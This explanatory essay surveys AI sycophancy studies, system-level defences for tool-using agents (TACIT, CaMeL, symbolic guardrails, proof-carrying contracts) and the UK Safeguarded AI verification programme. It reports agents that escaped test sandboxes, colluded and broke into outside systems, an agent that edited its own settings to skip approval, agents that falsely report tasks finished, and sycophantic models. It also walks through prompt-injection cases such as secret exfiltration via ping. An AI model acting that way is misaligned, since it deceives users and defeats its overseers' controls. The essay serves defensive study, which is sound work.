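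Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. They sent each model 60 opening messages from people leaning one way or the other on a decision, and counted the considerations in each reply for and against that leaning. Every model gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning, with no significant trend since 2024. Models from different companies still differ. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic of ten models, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 scored lower. Such rankings depend heavily on which behaviour the test counts as sycophancy.

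It is less clear how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investments and charitable giving, with or without a chatbot's advice. The advice favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them further apart. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit almost vanished, and people were slightly less keen to use it again.

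This is encouraging about the average user, but the experiment measured single decisions after short conversations. It provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day during a crisis, and a small group of them could come to serious harm without changing the average.

Even a good measurement may soon be out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested nominally the same model through the same programming interface two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

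## Agents whose actions are checked before they run

Measurements of a model's behaviour can go out of date when the model changes. If the model acts through tools, engineers can rely less on these measurements by checking each action before it runs. A harmful action that fails the check does not run, no matter which model proposed it or why.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that includes a check of this kind. Most agents call their tools one at a time, but an agent that uses TACIT writes short programs in Scala. Before a program runs, Scala's compiler (the software that translates code into executable form) works out which resources the program could use. If these include any the agent has no right to access, the compiler rejects the program with an error message, and the agent can try again.

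### Access rights in a program's types

An access right is an unforgeable token that a program must hold to use a resource, such as a folder or a website. (Odersky and colleagues use the traditional term, "capability".) Programs usually inherit all the permissions of the person who starts them, but under a system of access rights they can use only the resources someone has given them access to.

Older systems of this kind check for the token while the program runs. Scala's compiler can check before the program runs, because Scala can record access rights in types. A type specifies what kind of value something is. For example, `String -> Int` is the type of a function that takes text and returns a whole number. With *capture checking*, an experimental feature of Scala, the type also lists every access right that the function could use. This list, written in braces, is called the capture set.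 A function of type `String ->{mail} Int` also takes text and returns a whole number, but it may send email while it runs. A function with an empty capture set is *pure*, which means it can compute a result but can't write a file, send a message or change anything else.

Odersky and colleagues set three requirements for the language in which an agent writes its programs:

- *Capability safety.* Programs can't forge access rights or hide the fact that they need one. Ordinary Scala has features that would allow this, such as commands that make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, so TACIT bans them from the agent's code.
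- *Capability completeness.* Every action that matters for safety requires an access right, unless the system can contain its effects while the program runs. A single function that reached the internet without one would make the capture sets misleading.
- *Local purity.* The types can restrict a particular piece of code to certain access rights, or to none.

Local purity lets an agent work on private data without leaking it. TACIT returns the contents of a protected file in a sealed wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. A program can transform the contents with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and seals the result again.

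### A program that passes and one that leaks

Suppose the charity's agent runs on a company's cloud model, which must not receive donors' records. The charity also has a smaller model on its own computer, which may. The agent could write this program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
val letter = requestFileSystem("/charity") {
  val record = readClassified("/charity/donors/anna.txt")
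  chat("Write a thank-you letter:", record)
}
println(letter)
```

`requestFileSystem` gives the program access to the charity's folder until the closing brace. `readClassified` returns Anna's record in its sealed wrapper. `chat` passes the record to the local model, which has no tools, and seals the model's reply. Finally, `println` prints the letter. The charity's staff can read it on their own screen, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`. The compiler accepts the program because the agent's own code never handles the record unsealed.

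Now suppose that instructions hidden in another file persuade the agent to print the record itself:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/charity") {
  val record = readClassified("/charity/donors/anna.txt")
  record.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

Inside `map`, `text` is the unsealed record, so printing it would send it to the cloud model. Printing requires an access right, here called `io`, so the function passed to `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit` (`Unit` means it returns nothing useful). But `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. The compiler reports that `io` "cannot flow into capture set {}", and no part of the program runs. The compiler would also reject a function that wrote the record to a file or sent it to a website.

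### Why the check works for whole programs

Joining pieces of code doesn't create access rights that none of the pieces had. If a program *p* consists of the pieces *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and *C* stands for the capture set, then:

*C*(*p*) ⊆ *C*(*p*₁) ∪ *C*(*p*₂) ∪ … ∪ *C*(*p*ₙ)

A piece of code can get a new right, such as access to a folder, only by calling a library function that itself requires a right. A pure function holds no rights, so it can't get any.

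Suppose a rule limits a program to a set *K* of access rights. If every piece stays within *K*, the whole program does too, so the compiler can enforce the rule by checking each piece against its type. For code that handles unsealed records, *K* is empty, so each piece must be a pure function, and any combination of pure functions is also pure.

A rule against using two rights together would not compose in this way. Two pieces could each follow the rule by using only one of the rights, while the program built from them used both. The same problem arises with joint dependencies between abilities. TACIT doesn't need such a rule to protect the records. A program may have the right to read files and send email, as long as the code that handles the unsealed text can do neither.

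The protection also carries over from one program to the next. The compiler rejects any block that would return its access to a folder, so no later program can use that access. The letter stays sealed, and if the agent later asks for its length, it gets a sealed number.

### What the restrictions cost

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection by giving two agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with ten attacks that used hidden instructions, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to get the secrets directly. With the secrets sealed in the wrapper, neither agent revealed any in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Even if the trials were independent, 131 without a leak would only put the failure rate below about 2.3%, by the rule of three. The types support a stronger claim because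 they also cover programs that weren't tested.

The agents still completed 99% and 90% of the ordinary tasks when the wrapper sealed the secrets, compared with 83% and 88% without the wrapper.

Odersky and colleagues also compared typed Scala with ordinary tool calls on two public benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved with ordinary tool calls | Solved with typed Scala |
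|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five problems. On τ²-bench, at most 8% of the programs needed a second attempt, and the error messages usually helped the agent correct them within one or two tries. So models can write this kind of code, although they have had few examples of capture checking to learn from.

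The τ²-bench results are weaker evidence about how much the restrictions themselves hinder an agent. In the published list of functions, cancelling a flight requires no access right, and none of the customer data is sealed. Real restrictions would hinder the charity's agent more, because it has to email the letter to Anna and a sealed letter can't leave the system. Someone would have to add a trusted function that sends a sealed letter only to the address in the same sealed record. The charity would then depend on that function being correct, and the compiler couldn't detect that Anna shares her address with Ben.

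### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data an agent will read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which defends against this attack by separating the agent's plan from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. Another model extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its sources, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

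If the charity asks the agent to send a report to the address given in a document, nothing in the document can add a step to the plan. The document can still contain the wrong address, so the policy also has to limit where the agent may send the report.

Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures for the same models. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

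| Type of task | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Team messaging | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system had one successful attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's was arguably a false alarm. The agent booked the right hotel but showed the user reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but CaMeL completed far more of the office and messaging tasks when both systems used o4-mini.

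TACIT's setup for this comparison also appears less strict than the one described above. The agent was told that side effects inside `map` run immediately, and the listed functions for sending money and email require no access right. Much of the protection may therefore have come from keeping untrusted text away from the main model, which CaMeL also does.

According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL can't express local purity, and its labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. Fixing the plan in advance also makes some legitimate tasks hard, such as following a manual the agent hasn't read yet.

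### Ordinary checks on tool calls

Ordinary code can enforce many rules without a special language or interpreter. An airline can program its cancellation tool to return an error if the flight has already left. In τ²-bench, that rule appears only in the agent's instructions, so a model that overlooks it can cancel the flight anyway. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such checks symbolic guardrails and ask how many of an agent's rules these guardrails could enforce.

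They examined rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. Language models wrote the medical rules because the medical benchmark had none. Guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical agent. Of those 93 rules, 88 needed only simple checks.

Some of the remaining rules concerned tone, such as staying neutral. Others prohibited the agent from making things up or required it to hold a conversation in a certain order. The rest called for judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. A designer can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

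| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, the violation rate was necessarily zero, because Hong and colleagues used the same checks to define a violation. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, although it was statistically significant only for the car and medical agents. Agents probably completed more tasks because an agent whose action fails a check receives an explanation and can try something else.

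A guardrail can also fail if its inputs are wrong. The airline's guardrail checks that a customer owns a ticket by comparing the owner's ID with a user ID that the agent supplies. Someone who doesn't own the ticket could pass this check by persuading the agent to supply the owner's ID. Taking the user ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

These checks work only if someone has written the rules to check actions against. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no such rules. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as not doing "anything unsafe".

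### The model as an untrusted component

TACIT, CaMeL and symbolic guardrails all put the check outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, makes this a general principle. Attackers have repeatedly defeated models trained to resist them, first image classifiers and then language models. The paper therefore argues that designers should assume a model may request anything, just as operating system designers assume that any program may be hostile.

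A *reference monitor* outside the model then compares every request that could affect a protected resource with an explicit policy. It applies the same check whether a harmful request comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims. Security depends on the monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them, but not on the model's good behaviour. The position paper still recommends training models to resist attacks, as an additional defence.

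The position paper applies this principle to 11 real attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published one of them in August 2025. Instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file. The agent then ran `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds, with the secret as part of the address. Looking up that address sent the secret to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted `ping`.

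In this case the check was already outside the model, but the attack still succeeded because the policy was wrong.

TACIT would protect the keys only if someone had marked the settings file as protected. The keys would then be sealed. Running `ping` requires an access right and an address in ordinary text, so the compiler would reject any function that passed it a key, even if `ping` were a permitted command. If nobody had marked the file, the keys would be ordinary text and the compiler would accept the program. The protection would also fail if a permitted command could read files directly, because the keys would then never pass through Scala.

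A guardrail could have limited `ping` to known addresses, but only if somebody had foreseen this use. Sealing requires less foresight, since the charity has to identify its secrets but not every way they could leak. An ordinary sandbox, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach, doesn't help much here. As Odersky and colleagues point out, an agent may need both to read a private file and to contact a cloud model, and the leak consists of doing one after the other.

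### Agents that must prove each action safe

Some limits, such as a total budget, apply to many actions together. For these limits, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent accompany every tool call with a proof that a small program can check.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which the family can't inspect. They agree that it will spend at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed model has rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and controls all the tools. Before each call, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that the agent must prove. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the state *s* complies with the agreement, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the tool could bring about state *s*′ if it starts from *s*. Leaving out some details,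 the statement is:

for every *s* consistent with what the agent can see, and every *s*′: *C*(*s*) and *D*(*s*, *s*′) imply *C*(*s*′)

If the agent has already committed 900 euros, it can prove the statement for a suitable hotel that costs 1,000 euros including fees, but not for one that costs 1,200, because the statement is false for that hotel. The agreement doesn't need a limit on single payments. Each call assumes that the agreement holds at the start and guarantees that it holds throughout, so any number of calls can follow one another. Between calls, a separate control program has to preserve the agreement while prices change and messages arrive.

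Ciliberto and colleagues also describe reusable modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, each with its own proofs. Engineers can combine two modules if each module's proofs account for every change that running the other can make to it. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module's proofs have to allow for charges that arrive while that module is idle.

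Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold for any agent, even a malicious one, and computers have checked their proofs. The guarantees require an accurate model of what each tool can do, which is easier to write for a payment service than for a tool that acts on the physical world. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested whether agents can find the proofs they need quickly enough to do useful work.

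### Harm that passes the check

An agent can still do damage with the access it has. In TACIT, access to a folder includes the ability to delete its files, so the compiler would accept a program that deletes all of them. A program could also leak information by taking longer to run when a secret has a certain value. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks, as well as wrong answers, from their guarantees.

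An agent may also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Ng and colleagues propose that the harness accept a task as complete only when it has evidence it can check without trusting the model, such as a fresh run of a program's tests. Only two of the 12 public agent systems they audited documented anything similar.

The policy itself may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. They suggest that another model could look for such outcomes and show them to both parties before they sign. This would help only if the model finds the right outcomes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating people's wishes into formal policies as an open research problem, partly because an agent's task can change as it works.

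Users who are asked to approve risky actions may approve everything. Hong and colleagues count a compulsory confirmation as a symbolic guardrail, but it guarantees only that the user is asked. In another of the 11 attacks, a malicious support ticket made the code editor Cursor leak secrets, but only if the developer had turned confirmations off. Defenders of system-level checks reply that fixed rules can settle most cases, leaving people with fewer and more meaningful decisions.

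The trusted parts can have faults too. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking, but not yet the full restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses. Programmers who write trusted libraries can also exempt their own code from the restrictions, and must then make sure it is safe themselves. In an attack on the coding agent Amp, the agent edited its own settings file to add commands to the list it could run without approval.

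More capable models will be better at finding such faults. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that OpenAI described in 2026, in which agents escaped from isolated test environments during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards, and no outside attacker was directing the agents. They communicated with one another and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

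Some critics conclude that no such barrier will contain a sufficiently capable agent. The position paper replies that the barrier was incomplete because the download service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and its shared storage let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. That explains this failure, but it doesn't show that engineers can find every such route in a large system before an agent does. A better reply is that explicit rules make repairs more dependable. If the monitor works correctly, engineers can remove a permission without allowing anything they had previously forbidden, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist others.

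## The Safeguarded AI programme: proving systems safe against a model of the world

The proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues require from an agent depend on a model of what each tool can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for such a model of everything an AI system affects, which may include power grids, roads and people. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59m on Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of this idea.

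The scheme has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The AI system can remain a black box, because the certificate covers only its behaviour.

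Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests because tests have a poor record. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### A bound on the probability of harm

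The programme seeks a guaranteed upper bound on the probability that an AI system will break its specification. Suppose a system sets a town's water pumps once an hour, and its specification is that the pressure in the mains stays below bursting point for a year. The world model describes the pipes, the pumps and the town's demand for water. The verifier proves that no main can burst under any conditions the model allows.

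The model may be wrong, so some risk remains. Suppose that in any hour, whatever has happened before, there is a chance of at most ε that the model fails to describe what happens. The model then holds for all *n* hours, and the specification with it, with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues offer this formula as a very simple example. It has the same form as the bound that Watson and colleagues found for an aircraft's journeys. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives these results:

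| Chance per hour that the model is wrong | Upper bound on the chance of a burst main in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

If the verifier can prove only that the pumps are safe with 99.9% probability within the model, the bound rises by another 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every error in the model leads to a burst main. Justifying a value of ε is harder. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million hours of observation without an error, or about 340 years, to show that the model is wrong less than once in a million hours. Testing the pump controller directly to a similar standard, a 1% chance of failure per year, would take about 300 years. A proof therefore saves very little testing if the only evidence for the model is that it has worked so far.

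Designers can do better by making the model less exact. A model that predicts demand to the litre will be wrong every hour, while one that allows any demand up to the pipes' capacity will be wrong only if something happens to the pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much instead of too little. Some of the uncertainty is *Bayesian*, meaning the model gives it a probability, such as the chance that a pump fails. Some is *Knightian*, meaning nobody can give it a reliable probability, so the model lists what might happen and the proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The more the model allows for, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, just as the aircraft's monitor had to block more readings when the starting position was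 uncertain.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the system has no world model, to level 5, where it doesn't need one because the specification holds in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A single system can mix levels, with a more rigorous model of its own sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

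Specifications have a similar scale, which ends at level 7 with a complete account of what humans might want in every context. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications at level 3, which are handwritten rules about a few properties that are easy to express. The pressure limit on the water mains is a level 3 specification.

### ARIA's programme and its change of plan

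The original programme, published in early 2024 under David Dalrymple, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. Its political aim was to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that requires proof before it lets an AI system's plans take effect. One part would build the tools for writing models and proofs, another would train specialised AI systems to use them, and a third would apply both to real problems.

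In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its second phase closed. He said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills the programme needed, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

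Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, drew up the current plan. Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the £18m set aside for machine learning has gone to the tools instead. As a second reason for the change, Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme starts with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent because AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple told ARIA that people find out sooner in information technology than in other fields whether something works. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires between their sites, but many of these connections now run over the internet. Ammann hopes to move on from cybersecurity to hardware,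 energy, transport and medical devices.

The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. In one planned design, a database would accept a new statement only if it came with a valid proof, so agents could build on each other's results without trusting each other. The agents would also search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A small trusted program would do the checking.

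These changes make the programme more practical, but they alter what it would prove. The 2024 plan was to control what a powerful AI system could do in the world, whereas the 2026 plan is mainly to prove that software, chips and control systems are sound, often ones that an AI system has designed. Such proofs are valuable even if nobody agrees on a gatekeeper, but a verified firewall does not guarantee anything about the aims or actions of an AI system that is already allowed through it.

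The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all its funding for tools but still had some to allocate for applications. One recent project is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the project's aim as using AI to build formally verified software, especially the software that runs language models for their users. Other recent results are mathematical and concern how to join models together.

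### One language for many kinds of model

Even a town's water supply requires several kinds of model. Differential equations describe the flow in the pipes, a list of states describes the valves, probabilities describe the rain, and a neural network may forecast demand. Each kind has its own notation and methods of proof. ARIA wants a common language in which engineers can express and connect them all. Ammann compares the ambition to Codd's relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases are based.

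Ammann expects the language to come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine. ARIA supported the work in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which uses one such foundation, the *double operadic theory of systems*. Sophie Libkind and Myers set out this theory in 2025. An operad is an algebra of operations that combine several things into one and can be nested. Here the operations are wiring diagrams, which join several systems into a larger one that can be used as a part in another diagram. The theory is "double" because it also covers a second relation between systems, in which a simple model tracks a more detailed one.

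In the basic version, a system has a state, receives inputs and produces outputs. Its contract names a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. To certify the system, engineers prove two things:

- From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state.
- In a safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring also needs a certificate. Engineers have to show that the parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, imply every part's assumptions. They also have to show that the parts' guarantees imply the whole system's guarantee. If the parts and the wiring all pass, the whole system passes too.

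Suppose a water tank holds 10 cubic metres and releases half its contents every hour. If at most 5 cubic metres flow in each hour, a tank that starts with 10 or less will always have 10 or less, because at most 5 remain and at most 5 arrive. It also never releases more than 5 in an hour. This guarantee satisfies the inflow assumption of an identical tank downstream, so engineers can connect any number of them in a row. But if two tanks drain into a third, up to 10 cubic metres may arrive in an hour, and the third can overflow. Each tank still meets its contract, but the connections fail their check because the combined outflow of the first two tanks can exceed the 5 cubic metres assumed for the third.

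Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for the second relation. If engineers certify a simple model and the detailed system tracks its behaviour, the certificate also applies to the detailed system, so they can do the hard proof on the simple model. The same pair of rules covers systems that change in fixed steps, systems that change at random and, with a separate construction, systems that change continuously. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for later work.

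### Two stable systems that are unstable together

For continuous systems, Capucci and Myers consider stability, which means roughly that a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Suppose two online shops sell the same book, and each uses a program to set its price. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the two prices exceed their normal levels. Each program steadily moves its own price back to normal, but also reacts to the other shop's price with strength *k*. If *x*′ and *y*′ are the daily rates of change, then:

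*x*′ = −*x* + *ky*

*y*′ = −*y* + *kx*

If the other shop keeps to its normal price, each program is stable, and any deviation shrinks by 63% a day. But if both prices start £10 too high, they stay equal, and their excess *x* follows *x*′ = −(1 − *k*)*x*. After four days, the excess falls to £1.35 if *k* is 0.5 but grows to about £74 if *k* is 1.5. The pair is stable only if *k* lies between −1 and 1, and testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal this.

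To prove stability without solving the equations, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero in the normal state, positive everywhere else, and always falling. For the first shop, *x*² will do when the other price is normal. When it isn't, the rate of change of *x*² is −2*x*² + 2*kxy*. Since 2*kxy* is never more than *x*² + *k*²*y*², the rate is at most:

−*x*² + *k*²*y*²

This is a contract. The first shop's deviation dies away, apart from a push from outside of at most *k*²*y*². The second shop has the same contract with *x* and *y* exchanged. Adding the two together, and writing *V* for *x*² + *y*², gives:

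*V*′ ≤ −*V* + *k*²*V* = −(1 − *k*²)*V*

The right-hand side is negative as long as *k*² is less than 1, so the pair is stable under exactly the condition found above. Capucci and Myers assign each connection a function called the *slack*, which is the part of the decay that the coupling may cancel. Here the slack is *k*²*V*. When engineers join several certified systems, the slacks add up, and the proof works if some decay remains after subtracting them.

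Their own example is a chain, in which the first system affects the second but not the reverse. If the first shop ignores the second, the pair is stable for every *k*, but the sum *x*² + *y*² may not prove it. When *k* is 3, this sum can rise before it falls. The weighted sum 9*x*² + *y*² always falls, so it proves the pair stable, but someone has to find the right weights. ARIA wants to give this kind of search to AI, since a computer can quickly check the weights once an agent has found them.

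A compositional proof can also fail for a stable system. Suppose the second shop reacts in the opposite direction, so that *y*′ = −*y* − *kx*. The two reactions then cancel in the sum, which gives *V*′ = −2*V*, and the pair is stable however large *k* is. This can't be proved from the contracts when *k* is more than 1, because they record only the size of each push and not its direction. They are therefore the same as the contracts of the original pair, which is unstable for such *k*. Engineers would have to add detail to the contracts or accept a tighter limit on *k* than necessary.

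### What DARPA proved about its helicopter

ARIA's best precedent is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when ARIA announced its change of plan. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots.

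At the start, DARPA gave professional hackers, the "red team", six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves.

Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new code was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. They did some of this work compositionally, by attaching contracts to a model of the vehicle's architecture. The red team returned for another six weeks and could not break in.

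In the next phase, the researchers deliberately included software they had not verified. They ran it on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs). seL4's developers had proved that its code meets its specification and that it can keep programs in separate compartments from interfering with one another. The quadcopter now had two computers, one to keep it stable in flight and one to direct its missions and communicate with the ground. On the mission computer, seL4 separated the compartment holding the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, from the one holding Linux and a camera program.

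The researchers installed a similar arrangement on the helicopter, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The red team first tried to break into the vehicles remotely and failed. DARPA then gave them full control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. In six weeks, they could neither escape the compartment nor disrupt either vehicle's operation. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying, which destroyed the camera program but did not affect the flight. In a later demonstration, malware could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it arrived on a camera. A small verified monitor kept the helicopter inside that area, and seL4 protected the monitor from tampering.

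This is a strong example of building safety from parts, because the researchers had to prove only that the Linux software could not affect the rest of the system, and didn't need to know anything else about it. The red team's failure to break in over six weeks is useful evidence that the proofs applied to the real vehicles, although it would not prove much by itself.

In their proofs, the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. In the early tests, they also assumed that attackers had no physical access. The proofs didn't rule out jamming, which could still stop messages from arriving, or stolen credentials, which could let an attacker send valid ones. An aircraft whose software has no memory errors can also still fly badly.

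A test of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, shows how much such omissions can matter. Other researchers tested it and several other compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs in total. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. In the verified middle part, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler, despite using six years of computing time.

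Verifying seL4 also took a lot of work. Fisher and colleagues report that it has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof, and that the proof took 11 person-years on top of two for the kernel itself. Donaldson gives smaller figures of 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, which is still about 19 lines of proof for every line of code.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

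*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, compares guaranteed safe AI with the methods structural engineers use to model physical forces and estimate tolerances. Guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond those methods, because it adds a formal definition of safety and its proponents hope for very strong proofs. A bridge designer can measure the steel and leave a margin for error, but proving that an AI system won't harm people would require modelling how people respond to it, and nobody can do that nearly as accurately as engineers calculate stress.

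Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. That is true, but for the water pumps the weakened guarantee could be a bound of 58%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that should be predictable enough for an adequate world model. This argument is less convincing, because an AI system with harmful aims has to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan. People might also be unable to inspect the AI system's own predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they would rather list what people might do than predict it.

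Their most general answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, similarly argues that a proof's limits give it meaning because other people can examine them. Making assumptions explicit is a good reason to write a world model even if nobody can prove much with it. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and people may trust a precise bound more than a tester's vague assurance.

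Capucci and Myers's rule connects a simple model to a detailed one, but no proof can show that the most detailed model matches the real pipes in the ground. That requires measurement. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Harm can be even harder to define than to predict. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could use neural networks to recognise things that nobody can define exactly. The proof would then depend on those networks, and TaxiNet's trouble with a painted line gives reason to doubt their reliability.

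Some defenders argue that there is no alternative to proofs, because a sufficiently capable AI system will find every flaw in a system that has no proof of safety. That may be right about software, but it gives no reason to think that such proofs are possible for systems that deal with people.

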